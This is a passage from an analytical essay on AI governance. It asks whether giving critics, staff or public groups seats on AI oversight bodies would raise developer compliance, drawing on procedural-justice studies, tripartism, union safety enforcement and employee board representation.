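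Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reached much the same conclusion after reviewing newer work. They say their objection goes beyond the lack of randomised experiments. They think people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that fairness would reduce violence or theft, because nearly everyone already accepts that the law should forbid these. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* also describes the causal evidence as thin, and argues that tactics that do win compliance need moral scrutiny. Offering a seat on an oversight body only to make a developer more compliant would probably warrant such scrutiny.

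Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from several fields are together enough to justify reform. Some later evidence supports him on the link between fairness and legitimacy. In *Procedural justice theory*, Posch used a Scottish police trial and several randomised experiments with online participants, and concluded that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are.

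A field trial that Telep himself worked on partly supports each side. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 120 crime hot spots in three cities between officers trained in procedural justice and officers working under standard conditions. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made far fewer arrests, and crime incidents fell by 14 per cent relative to the other hot spots. Residents were less likely to see the police as harassing people or using unnecessary force, but they did not regard the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair policing may well have reduced crime, but the trial gives little reason to think it did so by increasing legitimacy.

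Nagin and Telep's point about lifetimes may apply less to a new AI oversight body, because developers have little history with it and their first dealings could shape their opinion. The people who run AI companies may still have firm views about regulators in general. A fair hearing also has more room to change minds about an AI safety rule than about the law against theft, because the rule may require something a company has never thought of as its duty, such as waiting for outside testers.

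### The person heard and the person who must obey

In almost all of these studies, the people who had a say also had to obey. Factory managers commented on a rule for their own factories, and students voted on their own penalties. The evidence therefore applies to giving developers seats on an oversight body. If a critic gets a seat, any extra willingness to obey should appear in the critic, who has no model to test.

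Losers' consent has the same problem. A critic who loses a vote and accepts the result may stop campaigning against the board, which helps the board but does nothing to make the developer comply.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* applies the all-affected principle to AI, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The chapter traces shared governance to Aristotle, who favoured a system in which all parties help to make the decisions that guide their actions. But safety rules mostly guide the actions of developers. The chapter gives democratic reasons for hearing everyone else, and these may be good reasons even if hearing them doesn't make developers comply more.

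A developer seat can also fail to reach the people whose compliance matters. A large AI company would probably send someone from its policy team, while engineers and executives decide whether to run a test or delay a release. The researchers in Vietnam insisted on meeting chief executives and did so at 64 per cent of firms. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked professionals about scenarios involving corporate misconduct and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with regulators. The cases were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that an engineer who never meets the oversight body will not care much how fairly it treats the colleague who does.

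Giving critics a seat on the board might still make a developer more willing to comply by raising public trust. If people trusted the board more because it included critics, politicians might find it harder to abolish, and a developer that defied it might lose customers. But this would only work if the public noticed who was on the board. The developer would also be complying because defiance had become riskier, rather than because it saw the board as more legitimate, so the effect is closer to that of detection and penalties.

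The developer's staff could be more receptive. According to research that Malesky and Taussig summarise, employees are more likely to follow their organisation's rules when its leaders consult them. Engineers who thought an oversight body was fair might likewise refuse to skip a test that it required. This effect would probably be small, because several things would have to happen in turn. Suppose a critic seat led 10 more employees in every 100 to consider the body fair, and each of those 10 became 10 percentage points more likely to object to a breach. That would add an average of one objector per 100 employees, which could be enough only if the objector's job involved the work in question, such as running the tests.

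Finally, the developer might respect a body more because it hears both sides, as a losing litigant may respect a court that also listened to her opponent. The evidence for this is weak. In the Australian study, directors' views of the inspectors' impartiality did not predict compliance, but 84 per cent of the directors said the inspectors had shown no bias against them, so there was little variation to study. Giving the developer its own seat would make it less likely to see the body as a tool of its enemies, but any rise in compliance would then probably be due to that seat rather than to the dissenters' seats.

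## How could a critic's seat change what a developer does?

A developer might think an oversight body is biased and still follow its rules because the consequences of breaking them would be too severe. So a critic's seat could raise compliance even if it didn't make the body more legitimate. The critic might notice violations that other members miss, warn the public, vote against excusing the developer, or take the developer to court.

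All of these can change the developer's calculation. Let *c* be the cost of complying with a rule, *F* the penalty for breaking it, and *p* the probability that a developer that breaks the rule will pay the penalty. A developer that cares only about money complies when

*c* < *p* × *F*

or, in words, when complying costs less than the penalty it should expect. The penalty can include lost customers as well as a fine.

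If complying costs $10 million and the penalty for not complying is $60 million, the developer complies only if *p*, the chance of being penalized, is above 10/60, or one in six.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Probability of penalty | Expected penalty | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic on the body | $10 million | 0.10 | $6 million | No |
| A critic joins and notices more | $10 million | 0.20 | $12 million | Yes |
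| A critic joins, but the developer hides more | $10 million | 0.12 | $7.2 million | No |
| A critic joins, notices more and wins a stricter rule | $15 million | 0.20 | $12 million | No |

A developer could hide more by, for example, putting less in writing or sending the body summaries instead of raw test results. In the last row, the stricter rule raises the threshold to 15/60, or 0.25, so doubling the probability is no longer enough unless the penalty also exceeds $75 million. The economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser warned in 1979 that tightening a standard too far can lose more through reduced compliance than it gains. A critic with limited influence might therefore do better to ask for more inspections than for a stricter rule.

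Real firms do not always calculate like this. Robert Kagan and John Scholz distinguished in 1984 between firms that break rules because it is profitable, firms that object to the rules on principle, and firms that are badly run. A badly run developer may only need someone to point out its mistake. Other firms would comply anyway, so a critic can add little there. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) reports a survey of 358 directors of nursing at Australian nursing homes, 42 per cent of whom agreed that their home's owner wanted to meet government standards whatever the cost.

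### Noticing violations and raising the alarm

The probability *p* depends on how often someone notices a violation and how often the body then acts on it. If a board notices 20 per cent of violations and forgives half of those, *p* is 0.10.

A critic can help notice broken commitments if she or the people she represents see things that inspectors don't. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a nursing home that promises to stop serving cold food. The inspector returns about once a year, but the residents eat there every day, so their council is the best judge of whether the home keeps its promise. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the residents is probably the staff. A union delegate might hear within days that a team had skipped a safety test, while a consumer advocate who attends four meetings a year might never find out. The consumer advocate could be better placed to notice problems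 after the model's release, when users complain.

Someone who notices a violation can also alert others. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and investigate when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because it can avoid checking agencies that have done nothing wrong. A critic with a seat on an AI oversight body could similarly alert the body itself, or the regulator, journalists and customers outside it. If customers leave as a result, *F* rises as well as *p*.

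Someone has to respond to the alarm, but legislators can each leave the work to a colleague, and board members could do the same. They also need to know whether to believe it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines what legislators can learn from alarms and patrols. A critic's credibility depends largely on how selective she is. Suppose 10 of every 100 model releases break a rule, and she objects to 9 of those 10. If she also objects to 9 of the 90 lawful releases, half her objections are right, and they are well worth investigating. If she objects to 54 of the lawful releases, only one in seven of her objections is right, and a busy board may stop listening to her.

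### Blocking leniency and going to court

A critic with a vote can make the body more likely to act on what it knows. On a nine-member board that needs six votes to pass anything, four members can block a decision, and three can do so if one of the other six is absent.

The four critics' influence depends on which decisions need six votes. Suppose the board notices 20 per cent of violations, penalises them automatically, and needs six votes to waive a penalty. If it has been waiving half of the penalties, four critics can block the waivers, which raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.20 and makes it worthwhile for the developer in the earlier example to comply. If the board instead needs six votes to impose a penalty, the four critics have to persuade two more members, and any four allies of the developer can block the penalty. A critic negotiating the terms of her seat should probably care as much about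 whether penalties apply by default as about the number of seats.

A right to sue helps a critic even when the rest of the board outvotes her. In medieval England, a private person could bring a *qui tam* action, suing on behalf of both the Crown and himself and keeping part of the penalty. Several American statutes still allow such suits. Ayres and Braithwaite note that after Congress strengthened one of them, the False Claims Act, private parties brought many cases, mostly against defence contractors suspected of defrauding the government. These cases show that people will sue if the law rewards them, but not that contractors became more honest. A critic on an AI board would usually have no such reward, and a technical case against a large developer could cost more than her organisation spends in a year.

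### Tripartism

Information, a place in negotiations and a right to sue are more useful together than separately. A critic who can sue but has seen no documents will struggle to prove anything, and one who can negotiate but not sue is easy to ignore. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving all three to a public interest group, which they called tripartism. The group and all its members would see whatever the regulator sees. The group would also join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and could sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. They meant this mainly for enforcing existing rules, and thought writing new ones would require a wider range of groups.

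Tripartism is meant to solve a dilemma about cooperation. In an example from the political scientist John Scholz, a regulator wants a firm to remove sulphur from its smoke. The regulator can be flexible about how the firm does this, or insist on every detail of the rules.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
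| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the regulator is strict or flexible, and being strict lets the regulator remove another 25 tons of pollution whether or not the firm evades. If both follow these incentives, the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which leaves the air dirtier and the firm paying more than if they had cooperated. But if they expect to deal with each other many times, the regulator can be flexible as long as the firm cooperates and turn strict when it evades, which makes cooperation the better choice for the firm.

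Cooperation requires a regulator with plenty of discretion and a long relationship with the firm. The same conditions favor capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firm. Rotating inspectors or tying them to a rulebook would make both capture and cooperation harder.

In this model, a regulator is captured when it starts to count the firm's costs as its own. Suppose the regulator values keeping 25 tons of sulphur out of the air at $1 million. Getting strict with an evading firm achieves that reduction but costs the firm $2 million. A regulator that gives the firm's interests more than a third of the weight in its decisions will therefore tolerate the evasion, and a firm that knows this will evade.

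Some sympathy for the firm is useful because it stops the regulator from demanding expensive extra equipment from a firm that has already cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. With Scholz's figures, however, the regulator stops making excessive demands on honest firms at exactly the point where it stops punishing cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that a professional culture could separate the two, with regulators disapproving both of colleagues who harassed cooperative firms and of those who went easy on evaders.

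The public interest group can go to court when the regulator lets an evasion pass, which makes harmful capture harder because the firm has to win over the group as well. If winning over each body costs $2 million and leniency is worth $5 million, the firm gains by capturing a regulator alone for $2 million, or a regulator and one group for $4 million. With two groups, the cost rises to $6 million and the firm would do better to comply.

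This arithmetic is less reassuring for a large AI developer. If releasing a model a few months early were worth $500 million, the developer could afford to win over many groups with donations, jobs or research access. A group that can't be bought would be a better protection. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whom no sensible company would have tried to bribe. If even one such group has the right to sue, the money the developer spent on the others is wasted.

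### Captured groups and zealous groups

Adding a second group to watch the first would raise the question of who watches the second. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to keep the seat open to challenge. Other groups should be able to compete for it, and the chosen group's members should be able to vote out a representative who has grown too close to the firm. A guaranteed seat would therefore have to protect the critic from removal by the body's majority while still letting the critic's own supporters choose a replacement.

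Braithwaite had once led the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which could name consumer representatives to committees that wrote product standards. In the early 1980s it could afford to fill only about 50 places at a time. It sometimes declined a place "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes instead, so that the committee knew it might still turn up. Ross Cheit, a scholar of safety standards, argued instead that what matters is who actually takes part. His objection seems especially strong for AI, where an outsider who turned up late might need months to understand the tests.

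Someone must also choose the group. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers suggested that political parties put their choices in their election platforms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a voucher that directs state funding to a group. Ayres and Braithwaite added that the state could give the seat to whichever group collected the most. Either method would give a critic some of the public authority she otherwise lacks, but voters might choose a famous charity over a small group that understands AI.

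A group could also be too hostile to the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that campaigners may prefer a fight to a useful settlement, because the fight attracts members and donations. In a 1991 study of 34 American states, Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. However, he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and they may complain more because enforcement is poor.

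They argue that exclusion causes much of this zealotry. A group that cannot influence decisions has only symbolic victories to offer its members, and a group without information cannot tell a cooperative firm from an evasive one, so it attacks both. Such mistakes weaken the incentive to comply. If the firm faces a probability *q* of paying the penalty even when it has complied, it will comply only when

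*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *F*

Suppose complying costs a firm $10 million, the penalty is $60 million, and a firm that breaks the rule has a 20% chance of being penalized (*p*). Complying then saves the firm $12 million in expected penalties, which is more than it costs. If a firm that complies still has a 5% chance of being penalized by mistake (*q*), the saving falls to $9 million, and the firm goes back to breaking the rule. If giving the critic access to test results removes those mistakes, it can raise compliance without catching more violations. A court should also throw out many unfounded claims, but a firm may suffer bad publicity long before then.

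An ambitious group might still push the regulator to ask for more than the law requires. Suppose the law requires 20 days of testing, the regulator asks for 20 and the developer offers 10. If they split the difference, they settle on 15. If a critic joins and asks for 30, the average of the three positions is 20. She would have to ask for more than 45 to leave the result further from the legal requirement than it was without her. This assumes that all three have equal bargaining power, but most critics would have less. Ayres and Braithwaite thought, based on studies of worker representatives, that weakness and apathy were more common problems than zeal.

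They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and call for practical trials to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite remains confident in tripartism, arguing that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. He cites several studies as evidence that responsive regulation works, but that approach also includes trying persuasion first and escalating to harsher penalties, so its success would not show that the third party made the difference.

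### How a critic's seat can fail

A critic who joins a board may be absorbed by it or may change its policies. The sociologist Philip Selznick made this idea, which he called co-optation, famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership to avert threats to its stability or existence. An organisation may share only the appearance of power, in which case the newcomers take on responsibility for decisions they do not control. But Selznick also found that the agency gave established local farming interests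 real power over its farm programme, and that they then changed its policies.

A critic can become less outspoken without being bribed. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators often go easy on firms because conflict is unpleasant, and a critic who meets the same friendly colleagues every month may feel the same way. She may also moderate her demands to seem reasonable, hoping to win something later.

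Participation-washing is the use of consultation to make a decision look shared when it isn't. Unlike in co-optation, the critic may keep objecting as strongly as before, while the developer cites her presence as proof that it listens. In *Beyond the Façade*, Van Geuns (2025) accuses companies of funding advisory councils whose advice they can ignore, and of disbanding panels of ethicists that become inconvenient. He would judge participation by whether it shifted decision-making power and led to material changes, not by how many people attended. These tests are sensible, but his essay does not apply them systematically to any particular body.

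Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that the documents recommend involving stakeholders for reasons such as sharing power, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. The researchers also surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that, in practice, companies involved stakeholders mostly to serve commercial aims, such as pleasing customers, and to comply with regulation. The survey covered product development rather than oversight bodies, and a company can still learn something useful from people it consulted for selfish reasons. But the results suggest that a developer allowed to design its own critic seat would probably give it to a customer.

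A critic with real power can instead fail by causing deadlock. On the nine-member board, four critics can block anything the other five propose, but they need two of those five to pass anything themselves. Deadlock delays a model's release if the developer needs the board's approval, which some critics may welcome, but otherwise it leaves the developer free to do as it likes. Members may also escape deadlock through a bad compromise, such as adopting the critics' long list of tests with the industry's short deadline, which leaves too little time to finish the tests properly.

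Secrecy rules can make a critic ineffective even if she is neither co-opted nor outvoted. Tripartism relies on showing the regulator's information to every member of the public interest group, so that they can judge how well their representative is doing. An AI oversight body could hardly share a test report that widely if it explains how to make a model help with a biological weapon, and developers would resist sharing trade secrets. But a critic who must keep everything confidential cannot alert outsiders, and her supporters cannot tell whether the developer has captured her. The body could let her announce that she dissented and name the rule at issue, without giving details, or let her take the documents to a regulator or judge in confidence. Either option would preserve some of her threat to the developer.

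The real discussion may move outside board meetings. The chair and the developer might settle a matter by phone and bring the board a finished proposal. Ayres and Braithwaite think private conversations can help as long as any agreement comes back to all the parties for open discussion. But by then the others may have made promises to each other, and the critic's arguments may come too late.

The developer's conduct may stay the same in all of these cases, so an observer would need to look at how the body works to tell them apart.

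| Failure | What an observer would find |
|---|---|
| Co-optation | The critic's demands soften after she joins, similar groups outside keep theirs, and the body's decisions do not move towards what she used to want |
| Participation-washing | She keeps objecting, the developer advertises her involvement, and final decisions match the drafts she objected to |
| Deadlock | Proposals reach a vote and fail, and undecided business piles up |
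| Secrecy | She objects in closed meetings, but her supporters and the public learn of it only when documents come out later |
| Discussion elsewhere | Proposals arrive complete and pass with little debate, while diaries or emails show earlier meetings without her |

Critics who have stopped objecting are the hardest to interpret. If the body's decisions have moved towards a critic's earlier demands, she may have got what she wanted. If they haven't, she may have been co-opted, or she may have seen evidence that changed her mind. In that last case, she should be able to tell her organisation what the evidence was, unless secrecy rules forbid it.

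## What happened when workers gained a formal role in safety and on company boards?

Workplace safety law offers the closest thing to a real test of giving critics a formal role in oversight. Since 1970, American employees have had the right to call in the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to accompany its inspectors, and to attend the meetings before and after inspections. Trade unions can train employees to use these rights and defend them if a manager objects, so comparing workplaces with and without unions shows roughly what organised critics add to a regulator's work. Several European countries have gone further and reserved seats for employees on company boards. Evidence on cause and effect is also stronger here than in most fields, because close union votes and changes in the law have sometimes put very similar firms under different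 arrangements.

### Unions and safety inspections

Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, compared union and non-union factories in the United States, using inspection records and census data for 1985. The union factories had more inspections, more worker participation in them, more cited violations and higher penalties, and the differences were large. However, more dangerous conditions at the union factories could explain all of these differences, because unsafe machines give workers more reason to join a union and inspectors more reason to visit.

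*Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2020) gets round this problem by comparing what happened after unions narrowly won the right to represent a workplace with what happened after they narrowly lost. American unions usually gain that right by winning a majority in a ballot, and a workplace where 51 per cent voted for the union is probably much like one where 49 per cent did. The study used 31,052 workplaces that held a ballot between 1985 and 2009.

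| Outcome | Estimated effect of a narrow union win |
|---|---|
| OSHA inspections | 7.2 more a year per 1,000 workplaces, against an average of about 30 |
| Union representative present, if there is an inspection | 27 percentage points more likely |
| Violations cited | 2.2 more a year per 100 workplaces |
| Penalties | $139 more a year per workplace (weaker evidence) |
| Reported injuries | No statistically significant change |

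All the extra inspections came from complaints. OSHA schedules other inspections centrally, without regard to unions, and these did not increase, which suggests that the unions caused the rise. Inspectors were also about as likely to find a violation as before, so the unions do not seem to have prompted many fruitless inspections. When inspectors did find something, they cited more violations or more serious ones.

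More citations do not show whether employers behaved better or worse, since the same hazards would produce a longer list if someone pointed them out. The average workplace in the sample could expect an inspection about once in 33 years, and a union shortened that to about 27. If a rule costs $1,000 a year to follow, an owner who cares only about money and assumes that every inspection will catch him will obey it only if the fine exceeds about $33,000 without a union, or $27,000 with one. Few OSHA fines were anywhere near that large, so the extra enforcement may well have changed little in these workplaces.

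The evidence on injuries fits this, though it is poor. OSHA's records miss most workplace deaths, and a union may increase injury reporting, so Sojourner and Yang put little trust in their own result. An earlier version, Sojourner's *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (2014), concluded that either unions had little effect on deaths or the measure was too noisy to tell. In 2018, Ling Li, Shawn Rohlin and Perry Singleton used a similar design with better accident data and found no effect on accident rates.

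The comparison of close votes also has a flaw, because the number of ballots jumps abruptly at the 50 per cent mark, which suggests that unions or managers sometimes changed very close results, for example through legal challenges. Sojourner and Yang adjusted for each workplace's earlier record and found no significant differences between the two groups before the vote, so the flaw probably does not explain the whole result. They may also have underestimated the effect of an established union, because only about half of the unions that win a ballot sign a contract with the employer.

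Non-union workers have most of the same legal rights, but Sojourner and Yang conclude that they rarely take part in inspections. A law that gives workers a formal role may therefore do little if nobody organises them. In 1991, Oregon required employers to set up joint safety committees. *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?* (Weil, 1999) compares inspection records for the two years before and after the requirement. The committees widened the gap in enforcement between union and non-union workplaces. If the same is true of AI oversight, a law that reserves a seat for "a staff representative" could achieve much more at a laboratory whose staff already have a union.

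### Coal mines

There is better evidence from coal mining that organised workers prevent injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, allowing for factors including size, age, productivity, past injuries and past penalties. The union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths (95 per cent confidence intervals). The interval for deaths is wide because there were few of them, 75 in the union mines and 278 in the far more numerous non-union mines.

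Yet the union mines reported over 25 per cent more injuries of other kinds, such as those caused by repetitive movement. Morantz thinks the difference is largely due to reporting. A miner without a union may keep quiet about a bad back for fear of losing his job, but nobody can hide a death from the inspectorate. The total number of reported injuries might therefore have suggested that unions made mines more dangerous. An AI laboratory with an active staff representative could similarly report more incidents than its rivals because its engineers felt safe reporting them.

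Morantz did not have close union votes to compare, so union and non-union mines may differ in ways she could not measure. She had no data on the miners' pay or experience. Following the same mine before and after a union arrived would have helped, but only about 6 per cent of the mines changed union status, and many of those were going through economic upheaval at the time. Most scholars think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case the true benefit is larger than she estimated. It would be smaller if the owners who neglect safety are also the best at keeping unions out. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s generally found either no benefit or more reported injuries in union mines.

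Tougher enforcement explains only part of the difference. Weil found that in the early 1980s union mines had more inspections, got less time and fewer extensions to fix violations, and were less successful in getting penalties reduced on appeal. Unions seem to have made leniency harder to get, and a critic with a vote on an oversight body might do the same. Morantz's *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?* (2011) found a similar pattern in more recent data, with longer and more frequent inspections at union mines and higher fines for non-trivial violations. But these differences in enforcement shrank sharply as mines got bigger, while the difference in serious injuries was clearest at big mines.

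Something else must have protected miners at the big mines, possibly the safety committee that the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, set up at each mine. Committee members carried out their own inspections, and their contract with the employers let them shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases, which is a stronger power than a right to complain. The law also required inspectors to visit every underground mine four times a year, so a regulator could back up a complaint or warning. An AI developer's staff would have neither the power to stop work nor the support of regular inspections unless the law or a contract provided it.

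### Employees on boards

Board seats give workers a say in how a company is run, but not necessarily much control. The best evidence comes from Germany, where the law used to reserve for employees a third of the seats on every stock corporation's supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. In 1994 Germany dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most of those founded before 10 August that year had to keep their employee directors. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded just before and just after that date in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Firms with employee directors invested more in equipment and buildings and outsourced less. They did not pay higher wages, and there was no clear effect on profits.

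In 1991, Finland gave employees at firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation. *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, compared firms above and below that size before and after the law. Employees were no less likely to quit, and their jobs improved slightly at most, on measures that included health. In Norway, Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues found that firms with employee directors paid more because these firms tended to be larger and more unionised. Once they took account of both, employee directors made little if any difference to pay.

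None of these economists measured whether firms broke rules. Accounting researchers have studied whether companies with employee directors avoid less tax, but most tax avoidance is legal, so less of it would not necessarily mean fewer broken rules.

The effects on firms may be so small for several reasons. Employees with a third of the seats cannot block an ordinary majority decision. At large German companies they have half the seats, but Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, points out that the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties. The board also meets only a few times a year and leaves daily decisions to managers. The three countries already had strong unions or other ways for employees to negotiate, so a seat on the board may have added little. In Finland, interviews and surveys suggested that the seats helped people share information without giving employees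 much more power.

A minority may still be enough to catch a violation, since one director who reads the right document can ask about it without winning a vote. But employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when the company admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. They may not have known about the software. Employees also had less reason to look for this kind of violation than for a loose mine roof, because the cheating helped sell the cars they built and the fumes harmed people outside the company. This is only one company, so it doesn't show what employee directors do on average.

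That difference matters for AI. Miners who enforce a safety rule protect themselves, but if a laboratory skips a test for whether its model can help someone hack a hospital, the hospital's patients bear most of the risk, and the laboratory's staff might gain from the earlier release. The studies of unions are therefore good evidence that organised workers can help enforce rules that protect workers, but much weaker evidence that they can help enforce rules that protect other people.

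### What is different about AI laboratories

Staff at an AI laboratory may nevertheless care about outsiders more than most employees do. Many of them joined because they were worried about what AI could do, and in a large enough catastrophe they would be victims too. They also know far more than any regulator about what happens inside the company. Ferreras quotes an open letter in which current and former AI workers said they were among the few people who could hold their employers to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out.

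Employees of AI companies can also quit, which is a bigger threat from a leading researcher than from a miner. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear their staff will conclude the company is doing wrong, because it would then struggle to keep and hire talent. Lovely makes a similar argument in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He reports that Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted in 2026 to form a union, the first at a leading AI developer, and that their concerns were about military uses of the company's models, not pay.

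So far this leverage has had mixed results. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after its staff objected, but Palantir then took it over. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified work, and Google signed a deal to do it anyway. Lovely takes this as a sign that letters and protests no longer work, which may be why a union looked attractive. But these disputes were about which customers to serve, and employees who object to military work may not feel as strongly about a missed deadline for a safety report.

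Money can weaken the threat to leave. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, by Lovely's account, Google raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares. If delaying a model cut a company's value by 5 per cent, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000. She might well accept that loss to prevent a disaster, but she would probably be less willing to accept it over a paperwork violation she thought was harmless.

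Staff may also agree with their managers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A day later, the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A representative who agrees with the chief executive is not a dissenter, however sensible their shared view is. Staff may even want less oversight than the board does. In 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman brought him back.

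### Two chambers

The sociologist Ferreras thinks employees need a veto. Under her proposal, a company would have one chamber for the people who invest capital and another for those who invest their labour. The two chambers would jointly elect the top managers, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She compares today's corporation to a Britain governed by the House of Lords with no House of Commons.

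She thinks AI needs this more than other industries because nobody can define its purpose and risks in advance. A regulator can require seat belts because it knows what a car is for, but AI developers keep changing both their methods and their aims. By the time a regulator understands a model well enough to write a rule, the developer may have moved on. She therefore thinks states must choose between rules that stifle good work and regulators that the industry captures, whereas staff with real power inside the company could raise ethical concerns each time it makes a decision.

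This would give employees much more power than a German board seat does, because they could stop the company from building a dangerous model even if every shareholder representative wanted to go ahead. The disappointing results from Germany, Finland and Norway therefore provide little evidence about whether Ferreras's plan would work. She offers no evidence of her own that it would make companies safer, and safety was not her starting point. According to the British magazine Prospect, she began by asking why people whom society treats as equal citizens have no say at work.

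The veto would be most useful if a release needed the approval of both chambers, because employees could not block a release that managers could make on their own authority. Many violations also happen in day-to-day work, for instance when a manager shortens a test to meet a deadline, and neither chamber might hear of them until much later. The miners' power to close a section would be a better precedent for these cases. A laboratory could let the people who run its safety tests halt a release until they have finished testing.

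Shareholders would also have a veto, so employees could not force the company to adopt a stricter policy. The employees' chamber would still exclude everyone outside the company, perhaps including the contractors who label data or test models for harmful answers, even though some of them see problems before anyone else does.

### Proposals for staff seats in 2026

Other proposals follow European practice more closely. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026) would require firms with 50 to 1,000 employees to give workers a third of their board seats, as it says Sweden does. The proposal is meant to keep workers involved as AI changes their jobs, so it is aimed at employers in general. Employees would hold a minority of seats, as they did in the German firms that Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied.

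The campaign for a staff voice inside AI laboratories is newer. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic want a bigger say on safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), and some employees have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Institutes at Oxford and Harvard planned a conference on worker voice in AI at the Palace of Westminster for 20 November 2026. Its announcement, Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, offered 100 places to policymakers, laboratory staff, unions and scholars. The day was to end with a public pledge, at a session where Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, was due to speak. A pledge could increase support for staff representation, but a company that created a staff seat voluntarily could usually abolish it.

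A staff director would also have divided loyalties, because company law generally requires directors to act in the company's interests and keep its secrets. Someone who is not a director might be freer to report a danger. The American evidence suggests protecting an elected staff representative from dismissal and giving them the right to call in an outside inspector and accompany the inspector through the laboratory. This would work only if a regulator had the power to inspect and enough expert staff to respond to complaints.

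Power that depends on the threat to leave may also be temporary. Lovely points out that AI researchers are trying to automate their own work and will lose their leverage if they succeed. A seat guaranteed by law would outlast that leverage, but its holder might represent far fewer people and know much less about what the company's systems were doing.

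## What happened when consumers, patients and environmental groups sat on regulatory boards?

Workers with a role in safety mostly enforce rules that protect workers. But the people a failure would hurt most are often outside the firm, such as a surgeon's patients or residents of towns along an oil tanker's route. Some governments have given these people, or groups that represent them, a formal role in regulation. These roles are the closest precedent for seating critics from the public on an AI oversight body.

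Few studies of these arrangements measure compliance.

| Setting | Who had a formal role | What they could do | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical boards | Members of the public | Vote, always as a minority | How often boards disciplined doctors (enforcement) |
| US electricity regulation | Publicly funded consumer advocates | Give evidence and appeal, without a vote | Utilities' permitted profits and prices (stringency) |
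| US fishery councils | Mostly commercial and recreational fishers | Vote on catch limits | Who held seats and how members voted |
| Co-managed fisheries | Local fishers | Help to make and enforce the rules | Mixed outcomes, including compliance in one study |
| Negotiated rules in the US | Firms, campaign groups and the agency | Agree on a draft rule | Lawsuits and satisfaction (acceptance) |
| EU agencies | Industry, consumers, employees and academics | Advise | How the groups are set up |
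| Oil shipping in Alaska | Local communities, fishers and environmental groups | Inspect, commission research and advise | No systematic comparison |

### Public members on medical boards

State medical boards in the United States license doctors and discipline them for misconduct. Doctors hold most of the seats, but nearly every board has some members from outside the profession. If doctors tend to go easy on each other, adding outsiders should make a board stricter.

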